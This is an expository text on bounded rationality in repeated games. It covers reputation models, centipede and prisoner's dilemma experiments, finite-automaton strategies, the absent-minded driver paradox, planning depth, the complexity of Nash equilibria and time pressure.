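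The argument goes as follows, with the same dollar payoffs and n rounds left.

1. If Row ever does something that tit-for-tat would not do, Column learns that Row is a maximiser. Backward induction then applies to the rest of the game, and both earn $1 a round.
2. Column could cooperate until Row first defects, and defect from then on. If Row is playing tit-for-tat, this earns $2 in every round. Otherwise it earns at worst $1 less in total than constant defection. On average, Column therefore gains at least qn − 1 dollars over constant defection, so Column's equilibrium strategy must do at least as well.
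3. By imitating tit-for-tat, Row ends up within $3 of whatever Column earns. When Column has just cooperated, this makes imitation worth at least q(n − 2) − 6 dollars more to Row than constant mutual defection.
4. Defecting now instead would gain Row at most $2, once. Row therefore imitates tit-for-tat as long as n is above 8/q + 2.

If Column thinks there is a 10% chance that Row is a tit-for-tat player, Row keeps imitating one while more than 82 rounds remain. This bound is conservative, so cooperation may last much longer. Kreps and colleagues give a case with other payoffs in which their bound allows defection in the last ten rounds, although it should occur only in the last one. They also prove that the number of rounds in which either player defects has a limit that depends on q but not on the length of the game, so in a long enough game the players cooperate nearly all the time.

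Neither player makes a mistake in this model. Column's belief is correct if one person in ten really does reciprocate automatically. Kreps and colleagues show that cooperation can survive even if Column knows that Row is a maximiser, as long as Row isn't sure that Column knows. Row then keeps pretending to reciprocate automatically, and Column pretends to be fooled because doing so gives Column a higher payoff.

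The result depends on what kind of unusual opponent the players have in mind. If the only doubt is whether one particular player enjoys mutual cooperation, both defect throughout. If each player has this doubt about the other, long cooperation becomes possible, but constant defection remains an equilibrium.

### Chess players and the centipede

McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, found that first movers rarely took the money at once, a share Levitt and colleagues put at roughly 5%. McKelvey and Palfrey proposed an explanation similar to the reputation model, in which players are unsure what kind of opponent they face. A replication, *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015), found that play moved towards the equilibrium somewhat faster over ten rounds.

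In *Field centipedes*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) tested the game on highly ranked chess players, who are practised at reasoning backwards. When chess players played one another, 69% of first movers took at once, and so did all 26 grandmasters. Students reached the backward induction outcome about ten times as often when they faced chess players as when they faced other students. Facing chess players probably changed the students' expectations rather than their ability to reason. Chess players took at once less often when they faced students.

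Levitt and colleagues recruited 206 chess players at two American tournaments and found nearly the opposite. Only 3.9% of first movers ended the game on their first move, and none of the 16 grandmasters among them did.

The chess players in the centipede experiment also played a game called race to 100. In one version, two players take turns adding a whole number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins $10 while the other gets nothing. Working back from 100 shows that the second player can always win by bringing the total to 10, 20, 30 and so on. Nearly 60% of the chess players solved this version, yet none of those who played it perfectly ended the centipede game at the first move. They passed almost 84% of the time, about as often as people who showed no skill at the race.

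These players therefore can't have passed mainly because they were unable to reason backwards. In the race, unlike the centipede, a player who knows the winning numbers doesn't have to predict the other's moves. There is also no surplus to share, so neither trust nor generosity matters. Levitt and colleagues conclude that the centipede is a poor test of backward induction because players have so many other reasons to pass.

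This conclusion doesn't explain why two groups of chess players behaved so differently. In the earlier experiment, players knew they faced another chess player. In the later one, they sat in separate rooms and remained anonymous, so they had to infer from the setting that their opponent played chess. Since a one in seven chance that the opponent will pass is enough to make passing worthwhile, even slightly less confidence about the opponent could change many people's choices. But anyone approached at a chess tournament would probably guess that the opponent played chess, so the difference in information is at best part of the answer.

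### How slowly cooperation unravels

In experiments with ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, most people cooperate at first. Friedman and Oprea report that cooperation starts to break down around the fifth round and is rare after the eighth. Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker found in 1986 that people defect earlier with practice, but James Andreoni and John Miller found the opposite in 1993.

In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) reanalysed five earlier experiments and ran a new one. People in the new experiment played up to 30 repeated games of four or eight rounds each, with a new partner for each game. Players always got 51 points each for mutual cooperation and 39 each for mutual defection. A lone defector got 87 points and the other player 5 under the harsh payoffs, or 63 and 22 under the mild ones.

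For each version, Embrey and colleagues calculated how confident a player must be to risk cooperating, assuming the partner will either always defect or cooperate until someone defects. The break-even belief is the probability of the second kind of partner at which a player expects to earn as much by cooperating until someone defects as by always defecting.

| Payoffs | Rounds | Break-even belief | Cooperated in round 1, games 1–15 | Cooperated in round 1, games 16–30 | Cooperated in last round, games 16–30 |
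|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 4 | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Harsh | 8 | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Mild | 4 | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Mild | 8 | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |

The two middle rows have the same break-even belief, but the eight-round game requires twice as many steps of backward reasoning. If people cooperate in longer games because they can't reason that far back, they should have cooperated clearly more at the start of the eight-round game, but the difference in round one was not statistically significant. Longer games seem to encourage cooperation mainly because there is more to gain if it works, and Radner's argument explains Friedman and Oprea's results in the same way.

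The new experiment also resolves the disagreement about practice. In the version with mild payoffs and eight rounds, the overall cooperation rate rose from 48% in the first game to 61% in the eighth, then fell to 52% by the thirtieth. An experiment that stopped after eight games would have found that practice increases cooperation.

Two kinds of learning have opposite effects on average cooperation. At first, many people switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice, they settle on a threshold strategy, in which they cooperate until a chosen round or until someone defects, and then defect for the rest of the game. In this version, the share of play that fitted such a strategy rose from 57% in the first game to 89% in the last, which made early rounds more cooperative. But people who expect a partner to defect in round seven also learn to defect in round six. Among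 pairs who both cooperated in the first round, the round in which cooperation most often broke down moved one round earlier for every ten games played.

At that speed, unravelling can take longer than any experiment. Embrey and colleagues estimated how each subject learned and simulated a thousand games. In the mild eight-round version, cooperation in round one stayed above 80%, though it was slowly falling. In the other three versions it soon dropped below 10%. When they gave the simulated players from the mild eight-round version the harsh payoffs, cooperation fell below 10% in fewer than 50 games, so the payoffs matter more than differences in how the groups learned.

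The evidence on the two theories of cooperation is mixed. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the reputation model directly and judged that it predicted behaviour well. But Friedman and Oprea cite a 1996 experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues in which cooperation declined steadily and some remained even in the last round, whereas some versions of the model predict an abrupt fall. Embrey and colleagues found that removing the most cooperative people from their simulations sped up unravelling only a little. Their data fit Radner's idea better in one respect, because in the mild eight-round version many people kept cooperating longer than was best against their actual partners, but this lowered their payoffs very little.

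## How does limited memory change play?

Abraham Neyman found that cooperation can also survive in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round when players can only use strategies that need limited memory. His players maximise exactly, unlike Radner's, who overlook small gains. They also know everything about the game and each other, unlike the players in the reputation model, who doubt one another's motives.

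Standard theory lets players choose any strategy, including ones that react differently to every possible history of play. Neyman points out in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that the number of strategies for a hundred-round prisoner's dilemma has more digits than there are letters in all the world's books.

### Strategies as machines

A finite automaton is a strategy written as a machine with a fixed number of states. Each state prescribes an action, and the current state and the other player's last move determine the next state. The current state is the machine's only record of the past, so the number of states measures how much memory the strategy needs.

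Tit for tat and grim trigger each need two states. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects, then defects for the rest of the game.

| Strategy | State | Action | Next state if the other cooperates | Next state if the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 1 (start) | Cooperate | 1 | 2 |
| | 2 | Defect | 1 | 2 |
| Grim trigger | 1 (start) | Cooperate | 1 | 2 |
| | 2 | Defect | 2 | 2 |

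The machines for tit for tat and grim trigger differ in a single entry. When the other player goes back to cooperating, tit for tat does too, while grim trigger stays in its second state and keeps defecting. Always cooperating and always defecting take one state each.

### Too few states to reach the last round

Suppose two players play the prisoner's dilemma for T rounds. In each round, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. A simple version of the result in Neyman's paper *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) concerns what a player can gain against grim trigger.

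1. Suppose the player's machine first defects in round t. Until then grim trigger has always cooperated, so the machine's next state has depended only on its current state.
2. If the machine had returned to an earlier state before round t, it would have gone round the same loop of cooperating states for ever. Its first t states must therefore all be different, so it needs at least t states.
3. A machine with fewer than T states therefore cannot wait until round T to defect for the first time.
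4. A machine that first defects in an earlier round t earns 3 points in each of the t − 1 rounds before, 5 in round t, and at most 1 in each of the T − t rounds after. Cooperating throughout earns 3T, which is at least 2(T − t − 1) points more. This is zero if t is the second-last round and positive if t is earlier.

The only profitable deviation is to defect in the last round alone, and the machine is too small to do it. If both players have at least two states but fewer than T, two grim triggers are a Nash equilibrium in which the players cooperate in every round. Over a hundred rounds each earns 300. A player with a hundred states could earn 302, and the equilibrium would collapse. (Constant defection by both players remains an equilibrium too.)

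The lasting punishment matters because a player facing tit for tat can defect in the third-last round, cooperate in the next and defect again in the last, which earns 5 + 0 + 5 = 10 points instead of 9. A machine with T − 2 states can do this because it can use its last two states twice.

The simple version doesn't explain much real cooperation, since people can keep track of eight rounds, and experienced subjects in the eight-round games described earlier cooperated in only 3% or 4% of last rounds. Neyman's stronger result allows machines with more than enough states to count the rounds. For any whole number k, if the number of rounds T is large enough and both machines have between T^(1/k) and T^k states, there is an equilibrium in which each player's average payoff is within 1/k of the payoff from full cooperation. For k = 2, the machines may have anything from √T to T² states, and each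 player averages at least 2.5 points a round. The players must mix, choosing their machines at random.

Cooperation can survive even if a machine has enough states to count to T. Suppose the players must also send each other the right messages as they play, and stop cooperating with anyone who sends a wrong one. If the messages are complicated enough, a player needs nearly all the available states to get them right, and has too few left to count to the last round.

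Limited memory no longer changes play once the machines are large enough. A player in a ten-round game can carry out any strategy with 1,023 states, one for each sequence of moves the other player might have made so far. Neyman shows that once the machines' size grows exponentially with the number of rounds, the equilibria are the same as in the ordinary game, so both players defect throughout. His later paper *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* shows that, in long games with smaller machines, almost any pair of average payoffs that the players could jointly produce can occur in equilibrium, as long as neither player gets less than they could guarantee themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma that guarantee is 1 point a round. The result holds even if only one of the two machines is limited.

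### When every state has a cost

Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied players who can use machines of any size to play a game that never ends. They care first about their average payoff, and among machines that earn the same they choose the one with the fewest states. They can replace their machine at any point in the game.

Steady cooperation is one of a huge range of equilibria in the standard infinitely repeated game, but this preference for simpler machines rules it out. If both players use grim trigger, neither ever enters the second state, so each can drop it and earn the same payoff. The remaining machine always cooperates, and the best response to it is to defect. Rubinstein compares this to institutions and human abilities that decay because nobody uses them.

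A threat can survive only if the states that carry it out are in regular use anyway. One solution is for the players to take turns being generous. Each machine has a "give" state and a "receive" state, and the two players start in opposite states.

| State | Action | Next state if the other cooperates | Next state if the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive | Defect | Give | Receive |
| Give | Cooperate | Receive | Receive |

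Each player gets 5 points in one round and 0 in the next, an average of 2.5. If one player refuses to give, the other stays in "receive" and the refuser earns 1 point a round, so refusing leaves that player worse off. Neither player can drop a state, because each state is used every second round. Both would do better by always cooperating, which gives each of them 3 points a round, but they can't make the threat needed to sustain it.

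Rubinstein proved that the players' average payoffs must either be 1 each or result from such a pattern of turn-taking. This is partly because both players always change their actions at the same time once play has settled into a cycle. If one player's action changed while the other's stayed the same, the second player could use the change as a signal and do without a state that served only to keep count.

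*Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* lets players simplify their machines during the game, whereas in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, Rubinstein and Abreu (1988) analysed players who choose a machine once, at the start. When the choice is fixed, cooperation can follow an opening of mutual defection. Suppose each machine defects for two rounds and then cooperates, but restarts if the other player cooperates during the opening or defects after it. Two such machines average 3 points in the long run. A player who drops a state can no longer get through the opening and then cooperate, and a player who always defects against this machine averages only (1 + 1 + 5)/3, about 2.3. If players could change machines, though, each would drop the opening states as soon as the opening was over.

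Rubinstein and Abreu proved that in symmetric games where each player has two actions, all equilibrium payoffs lie on one of the two diagonals of the payoff table. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players either mix rounds of mutual cooperation with rounds of mutual defection, or take turns exploiting each other. Rubinstein and Abreu call the change a "striking discontinuity" because even a vanishingly small penalty for using more memory states removes most of the equilibria.

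Limited memory encourages cooperation in Neyman's model and undermines it in Rubinstein's. In both, a player needs memory to punish the other player. Neyman's players also need it to know when the game is about to end. They have no reason to use less memory than the cap allows, so they keep the ability to punish, and the cap only stops them from exploiting the last round. Rubinstein's game has no last round, so by saving memory his players can only lose their ability to punish.

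Deducting points for each state a strategy uses can favour cooperation if the rules of the game punish defection. Suppose the game ends as soon as anyone defects. Always cooperating then needs one state, while defecting for the first time in the last round, T, needs T states and gains 2 points. If the deduction is at least 2/(T − 1) points per state, the gain is no larger than the deduction for the extra states, and both players can cooperate to the end. In a hundred-round game, a deduction of about 0.02 points per state is enough.

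### Choosing a simple machine can be hard

Both models assume that players find the best machine without effort. Rubinstein says that he accounts for the effort of operating a rule but not the effort of finding a good one. Itzhak Gilboa showed in 1988 that finding a best response to other players' machines is easy if the number of players is fixed, but becomes intractable as that number grows. Christos Papadimitriou showed in 1992 that even with one opponent, capping the number of states makes a best response much harder to find, although the resulting strategy is simpler to carry out. The problem becomes NP-complete, which means that no known method stays fast as the machines get larger.

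Choosing a rule and following it can reasonably be treated as separate tasks. A company may spend months designing a procedure that its staff can follow in minutes. But a theory in which players solve a hard problem perfectly when choosing their rules, and then can't count to a hundred when following them, describes only one kind of limit. It is most plausible where players arrive at their rules by trial and error or by copying others, but someone still has to show that these processes find the best small machine.

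### Remembering only the last few rounds

Another way to limit memory is bounded recall, in which players base each choice only on the last m rounds. Neyman distinguishes two versions. In Robert Aumann and Sylvain Sorin's 1989 version, players remember only their opponents' actions. In Ehud Lehrer's 1988 version, they also remember their own.

Whether a player can punish a defection for ever depends on how their memory is limited. Tit for tat needs only the other player's last move. A player who remembers both players' moves from the last round can also play grim trigger, by cooperating only if both cooperated in that round. A player who remembers only the opponent's last m moves can't, because after the opponent cooperates for m rounds, no record of the defection is left. Yet a machine needs only two states to play grim trigger, because it can stay in its defecting state for ever. A strategy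 that needs few states can therefore be impossible for a player who recalls only the opponent's recent moves. Conversely, any strategy that depends only on both players' actions in the last m rounds of a prisoner's dilemma fits in a machine with 4^m states.

Aumann and Sorin studied games in which one outcome is best for everyone, such as Rowena and Colin's, where each gets 2 if both choose C and 1 if both choose D. If the players repeat such a game many times, and each thinks there is a small chance that the other is following some fixed strategy with bounded recall, every equilibrium in definite strategies gives them close to the best outcome. As in the reputation model, a small doubt about the other player has a large effect.

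When players have opposite interests, as in ordinary matching pennies, a player with a slightly better memory than the opponent should not expect to win more often. A big enough machine can eventually win every round against a machine with m states, because there are only finitely many such machines and it can rule them out one by one until only the right one is left. But according to Neyman, Elchanan Ben-Porath showed that the larger machine gains almost nothing in the long run unless its size grows exponentially with that of the smaller one. The player with the smaller machine can choose a random sequence of heads and tails and repeat it. With 50 states there are 2^50 such sequences, about a million billion, which is far too many for an opponent with a few thousand states to tell apart. Lehrer proved a similar result for bounded recall.

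### The absent-minded driver

Memory limits also create difficulties for a person with no opponent. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a driver who sits in a bar planning the trip home. The first exit from the motorway leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. The second leads home, worth 4. A driver who passes both ends up at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and at either one the driver won't remember whether there was an earlier exit.

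The driver can't plan to take the second exit, because a plan has to treat both exits alike. Always exiting is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1. But suppose the driver continues with probability p at each exit. The chance of getting home is p(1 − p) and the chance of ending up at the motel is p², so the plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The driver's expected payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. The driver then takes the first exit a third of the time, gets home two times in nine and reaches the motel four times in nine.

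Someone deciding alone who never forgets their own earlier moves can't gain by randomising, because some definite plan always does as well. This driver can gain by tossing a new coin at each exit, because the driver then sometimes acts differently in two places that look the same. Tossing a coin once in the bar only selects one of the two fixed plans, so it can't be worth more than 1.

The same device weakens the simple version of Neyman's argument. A player with T − 1 states who faces grim trigger can cooperate for T − 2 rounds and then stay in its last state, tossing a coin to choose its action in each of the two remaining rounds. With the payoffs used above, the four equally likely outcomes give it 6, 5, 8 and 6 points over those two rounds, an average of 6.25, compared with 6 for cooperating in both. The proof therefore depends on each state prescribing a definite action.

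### Should the driver change the plan on the road?

Suppose first that the driver can't randomise and has decided always to continue. On reaching an exit, the driver thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting now seems to be worth 2 (an even chance of 0 or 4), and continuing only 1. Yet the driver's preferences haven't changed since the bar, and reaching an exit was certain all along.

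Randomising doesn't remove the problem. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 passes the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips in three, so three fifths of the exits this driver reaches are first exits. If the driver can now choose a new probability p for this exit and any later one, the trip seems to be worth

3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p)

This is 1.6 at p = 2/3 and reaches its maximum of 1.8 at p = 1/3, so the driver wants to exit more often. But a driver who expects to follow the new plan must also revise the estimate of which exit this is. The plan and the estimate are consistent only when the driver exits with probability 5/9. Evaluated from the bar, that plan is worth about 1.19, less than the original plan's 4/3.

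Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that there is no paradox, because a driver at one exit controls only the choice made there. If the driver expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit, the chance that this is the second exit is 2/5, so exiting now is worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 if this is the first exit and 1 if it is the second, which also averages 1.6. The driver is indifferent and has no reason to abandon the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that the best plan passes this test in every problem of this kind.

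The test depends on how the driver estimates which exit this is. Piccione and Rubinstein consider another rule they find reasonable, which takes the chance of each complete trip and divides it equally among the exits reached on that trip. This rule gives a two-thirds chance that the driver is at the first exit. Continuing then seems to be worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3, so the driver no longer wants to randomise.

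Piccione and Rubinstein's response, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), accepts that specific assumptions remove the conflict but denies that any of them is the only correct one. Gilboa treats the driver as two separate agents, each equally likely to come first and neither able to control the other. That game also has an equilibrium in which one agent exits and the other continues, with an expected payoff of 2, more than any plan made in the bar can achieve. Piccione and Rubinstein also ask Aumann and his co-authors why a driver should believe that a change of mind at this exit is no evidence of what the same driver will do at an identical one.

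All sides agree that continuing with probability 2/3 is the best plan to make in the bar. They disagree about what a driver at an exit can decide. If changing the plan at one exit makes the driver likely to change it at the other too, the decision at the other exit isn't fixed, and the reasoning that leads to 5/9 has some appeal. But a driver who follows that reasoning on every trip does worse on average than one who sticks to the plan, which seems a good reason to distrust it.

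### How much memory people's strategies use

If remembering takes effort, people should prefer rules with few states. Oprea (2020), in *What Makes a Rule Complex?*, paid people to carry out a series of rules by hand and then asked how much they would pay to avoid doing it again. They would give up substantial amounts to avoid complex rules, though experience and the way a rule was presented also affected how burdensome it was.

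Banovetz and Oprea (2023), in *Complexity and Procedural Choice*, tested whether the burden of tracking states changes people's choices. Their subjects chose repeatedly between options and learned about them from the results. The best rule needed a moderate number of states, and most subjects used a simpler one that often earned less. When a computer kept track of past events for them, they switched to the best rule. This is good evidence that the burden held them back, although they faced no opponents.

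People also use simple strategies against each other. In *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019) had subjects state their strategies for a game with no fixed end. Most of the strategies were always defect, tit for tat or grim trigger, none of which needs more than two states. This fits the idea that people try to use little memory, but not Rubinstein's prediction that cooperating players will drop the states they use for punishment. One possible reason is that some opponents defect, so a player who will meet many different people can't be sure that grim trigger's punishment state will go unused.

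Gill and Rosokha's study separates the difficulty of carrying out a strategy from the difficulty of choosing one. They had 394 students play 25 repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each with a three in four chance of continuing after every round. At the start of each game, each student picked one of ten strategies, which the computer then carried out. One strategy chose at random in every round, and the others needed at most three states each. The students also stated twice how likely they thought other people were to choose each strategy.

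At first, 187 of the students gave all ten strategies roughly equal chances, which is the belief of a level-1 player if level 0 picks a strategy at random. Others expected many people to always cooperate or always defect, the two strategies that need no memory. By the last game, only 113 still gave all ten strategies roughly equal chances. The share of students whose choices and beliefs fitted only level 1 fell from 15% to 8%, and the share who fitted only level 2 rose from 20% to 33%. Many of the rest fitted both levels or neither, so these figures are rough.

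Gill and Rosokha measured cognitive ability with a test of abstract reasoning and found that it was linked to higher levels of reasoning. They contrast this with work by Eugenio Proto and colleagues, who found that cognitive ability affects cooperation because abler people make fewer errors in carrying out their strategies. In Gill and Rosokha's experiment, a computer carried out the strategies people chose, which ruled out such errors, and ability no longer predicted how often people cooperated. It still predicted how well they reasoned about which strategy to choose.

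## How do limited time and computing power change play?

Even a player who remembers everything may lack the time or computing power to find the best move. Chess is the usual example because both players see the whole board and know the rules.

### Won, drawn and lost positions

Every chess position has a value. Either White can force a win, or Black can, or each can force at least a draw. In principle, backward induction finds this value by assigning values to the positions in which the game is over, then to the positions one move earlier, and so on back to the opening. Two perfectly rational players would therefore know the result before the first move, but the calculation is far beyond both people and computers for all but the simplest positions.

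Simon also tried a simpler procedure in the paper that estimated 10²⁴ variations for eight moves by each side. The player looks for a move that might lead to a clearly won position, then checks the opponent's replies. If every reply still leads to a win, the player chooses that move and has nothing to gain by searching further. If some reply spoils the win, the player tries another move. Simon applied this to two middle-game positions and examined fewer than 100 variations in each. The player only needs to recognise a clear win, not score every position precisely, but may miss a win that is hard to see.

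Computers have solved chess endgames with only a few pieces by working backward from the final positions. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used these solutions to check 24.6 million moves by online amateurs and 880,000 by the world's strongest tournament players, all in positions with six pieces or fewer. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a won position into a drawn or lost one, or a drawn position into a lost one. A player who gives up a draw may be gambling on the opponent's next mistake. But giving up a forced win is a failure to maximise whatever the player believes about the opponent, because the player could have won against any reply.

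How often players blundered depended largely on the share of available moves that were blunders. Amateurs behaved roughly as if they were 15 times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder, and the top players as if they were 100 times as likely. If half the available moves are blunders, amateurs would blunder 6% of the time and the top players 1%. If nine in ten are blunders, the rates would be 38% and 8%. Anderson and colleagues compare this rule to quantal response, though the rule treats all blunders as equally bad.

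The difficulty of a position affected the error rate more than the player's skill did. Among the amateurs, a 20-percentage-point increase in the share of available moves that were blunders raised the error rate more than a 600-point drop in the player's rating. A 600-point gap is large, since a player rated 400 points above an opponent scores about 91% against them.

### Looking a few moves ahead

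A player who can't search to the end of a game can look a fixed number of moves ahead instead. In the race to 100, players take turns adding 1 to 9 to a total, and whoever reaches 100 wins. A player who looks three moves ahead can see that reaching 90 wins, because the opponent must then leave the total between 91 and 99, and the player can reach 100 on the next turn. Seeing that 80 also wins requires looking five moves ahead, and 70 requires seven. A player at 65 who looks only three moves ahead sees no difference between moving to 70, which wins, and moving to 71, which loses against good play.

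Jehiel (1995), in *Limited horizon forecast in repeated alternate games*, developed an equilibrium theory of limited foresight. Two players take turns choosing actions in a game that never ends. Player i forecasts what will happen over the next nᵢ periods, including their own later choices, and picks the action with the highest average payoff over those periods. In equilibrium, these forecasts are correct. In a later summary, Jehiel (2018) explains that the players know the game tree but not how others will react in the distant future, so they have correct beliefs about the near future and none about anything later.

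Suppose Row and Column take turns changing their actions in the running game and collect a payoff after each turn. The familiar cycle through the four cells is then an equilibrium however far ahead each player looks. Each switch immediately raises the payoff of the player who makes it. A player who refuses to switch delays the cycle by two periods and gets a total of 2 over those periods, whereas any two periods of the cycle give at least 3.

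Jehiel proved that equilibria of this kind always exist when the players have finitely many actions, and that they always end in cycles. Unlike in Neyman's and Rubinstein's models, the players' memory capacity does not affect the set of equilibria. In a later version, *Limited Foresight May Force Cooperation* (2001), Jehiel found that short-sighted players can end up cooperating in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

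### How far ahead people plan

Psychologists have long argued about whether experts search further ahead than novices or mainly recognise patterns. Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, consider this debate important for artificial intelligence as well as psychology. Chess is so complex that researchers struggle to measure how deeply anyone plans, so van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, used a simpler game. Players try to get four pieces in a row on a board of four rows and nine columns, which still allows about 10¹⁶ possible unfinished positions.

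Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted a computer model to each person's moves. The model gives positions a rough score by counting patterns such as three in a row, searches ahead from the most promising moves, and sometimes leaves a pattern out of the count. Thirty people played five sessions against computer opponents. Their estimated planning depth rose by about one move, and they overlooked fewer patterns. Their ratings rose by about 90 points, which corresponds to an expected score of 63% against themselves at the start. The researchers attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. They found the same two changes in 1,000 users of a mobile app.

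The estimated depth of four to six moves is probably too high, because the model often keeps searching after its choice has settled. Versions of the model that stop earlier give lower estimates, but these still increase with practice. The experts were also better at remembering the patterns that matter in the game. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that this helps them judge each position faster and so search further in the same time.

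Another 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move. With more time, they planned slightly further ahead but played no better. According to the model, they also overlooked more patterns when they had longer, which cancelled out the benefit of planning further ahead.

Extra time improves play in some chess positions but not in others. In *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues compared two positions that had each come up more than 12,000 times in online games. In the first, the move that looks best at first glance is the best move, while in the second, a deeper search finds a move that raises the chance of winning by about 15 percentage points. Players with more time chose better moves only in the second position, where weaker players gained most. Two positions are too few to show how often extra time helps.

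### How hard is it to compute a Nash equilibrium?

Chess is hard because it is enormous, but finding an equilibrium can be hard even when the whole payoff table fits in a computer's memory. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium, as long as players can mix. His proof doesn't provide a quick way to find one. If two players have exactly opposite interests, a computer can find an equilibrium quickly by linear programming, a standard method of optimisation. (Chess players have opposite interests too, but their table would need a row for every complete plan of play.)

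Equilibria are harder to find in other games. In *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (2009), Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete in games with three or more players. Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng proved the same for two players in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2009).

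PPAD is the class of problems that one can convert into a search like the following. Imagine a building in which each room has at most one door in and at most one door out. You start in a room with a door out but no door in, and keep walking. You can never return to a room, because the first has no door in and each of the others has only the one you already used. The number of rooms is finite, so you must eventually reach one with no door out, which you would recognise at once. But if there are 2¹⁰⁰ rooms, the walk could take far too long to finish.

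"PPAD-complete" means that one can also convert any problem in the class into the problem of finding an equilibrium. A fast method for finding equilibria in all games would therefore solve every problem in PPAD quickly. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, though the two theorems don't rule it out.

Critics of equilibrium argue that these results make it a poor prediction. The computer scientist Kamal Jain argues that if your laptop can't find an equilibrium, the market can't either. If people reliably reached equilibrium within a reasonable time in every game, a computer could imitate them step by step, which would be a fast method for finding equilibria. This argument applies to learning as well as to reasoning, so it weakens the defence that players don't need to compute an equilibrium because experience will lead them to it.

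Defenders can reply that the theorems concern worst cases, so they show that some large games are probably hard, but not that the games people usually play are. Players who inherit a convention don't have to search for an equilibrium, and each can check that the convention is one by comparing their own actions. People may also accept an approximate equilibrium, as Radner's players do. Chen, Deng and Teng showed that getting very close is hard too, but theorists know much faster methods for a fixed margin of error, such as 1% of the largest payoff, though these are still slow for very large games.

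I therefore don't expect equilibrium in every large market with many different participants, but the theorems have little bearing on small games. A computer can solve any of the two-player games in the experiments described so far almost instantly, and the running example takes only a few lines of algebra, so PPAD-hardness does not explain why row players choose Top too often.

### Playing against the clock

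Deadlines make thinking time scarce even in small games. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann (2017) note in *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* that experimental economists had only recently begun to impose them.

Kocher and Sutter (2006), in *Time is money*, had people play the guessing game repeatedly under tight or loose time limits. The tight limit was 15 seconds, according to extracts from an earlier version in Decision Science News' *Time is Money*, and the loose one put players under practically no pressure. Under the loose limit, guesses moved towards equilibrium faster and players earned more. First-round guesses differed little, so the tight limit seems to have slowed learning more than it reduced the depth of initial reasoning. When players with 15 seconds could earn more by answering sooner, they decided much faster and their decisions were no worse.

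In the 11–20 money request game, time pressure appeared to have the opposite effect. Lindner and Sutter gave 80 students 15 seconds to read the range of requests and the bonus rule for the first time and choose a request. Fifteen students ran out of time. Another 80 saw the same screens but had three minutes.

| Request | Nash equilibrium | Three minutes | 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 8% | 8% |
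| 17 to 19 | 45% | 68% | 46% |
| 16 | 25% | 5% | 5% |
| 15 | 25% | 6% | 20% |
| 11 to 14 | 0% | 14% | 22% |

A statistical test distinguished the choices made in three minutes from equilibrium play, but not the choices made in 15 seconds. Lindner and Sutter say that the 15-second group's match with equilibrium may be a coincidence. A request for 15 would be a level-5 choice, and people with 15 seconds are unlikely to reason further than people with three minutes. Some of them more likely picked a number near the middle of the range. The hurried group also chose 16 much less often than in equilibrium, and more than a fifth chose numbers that equilibrium rules out. Lindner and Sutter could not reject, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that half the hurried players chose at random and the other half followed the equilibrium.

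A deadline might also change what players look at. A level-1 player needs only their own payoffs, while a level-2 player also needs the opponent's. In the running game, a hurried Row player who skips Column's payoffs can still work out that Top is better against a random opponent, but can't work out that Column will probably avoid Left. In *Complexity, attention, and choice in games under time constraints*, Spiliopoulos, Ortmann and Zhang used 29 games with payoff tables to test whether players under tighter deadlines search for less information and switch to simpler rules. They described each rule as a series of steps so they could rank the rules by complexity and check for changes in attention as well as in choices.

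### What a slow answer means

Experimenters can give people more time, but people decide how much of it to use. Evidence from chess suggests that a long response time is not a reliable sign of deep reasoning.

Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022), in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, compared more than 80,000 moves by players of grandmaster strength with the best moves found by a chess engine. Each player had at least two hours per game. Each extra minute spent on a move was associated with a 2.3 percentage point lower chance of playing the best one. Hard positions explain part of this, since players think longer about them and also make more mistakes. But when Sunde and colleagues controlled for the time left on the clock, the complexity of the position and the gap between the two best moves, the drop was still 1.6 points per minute.

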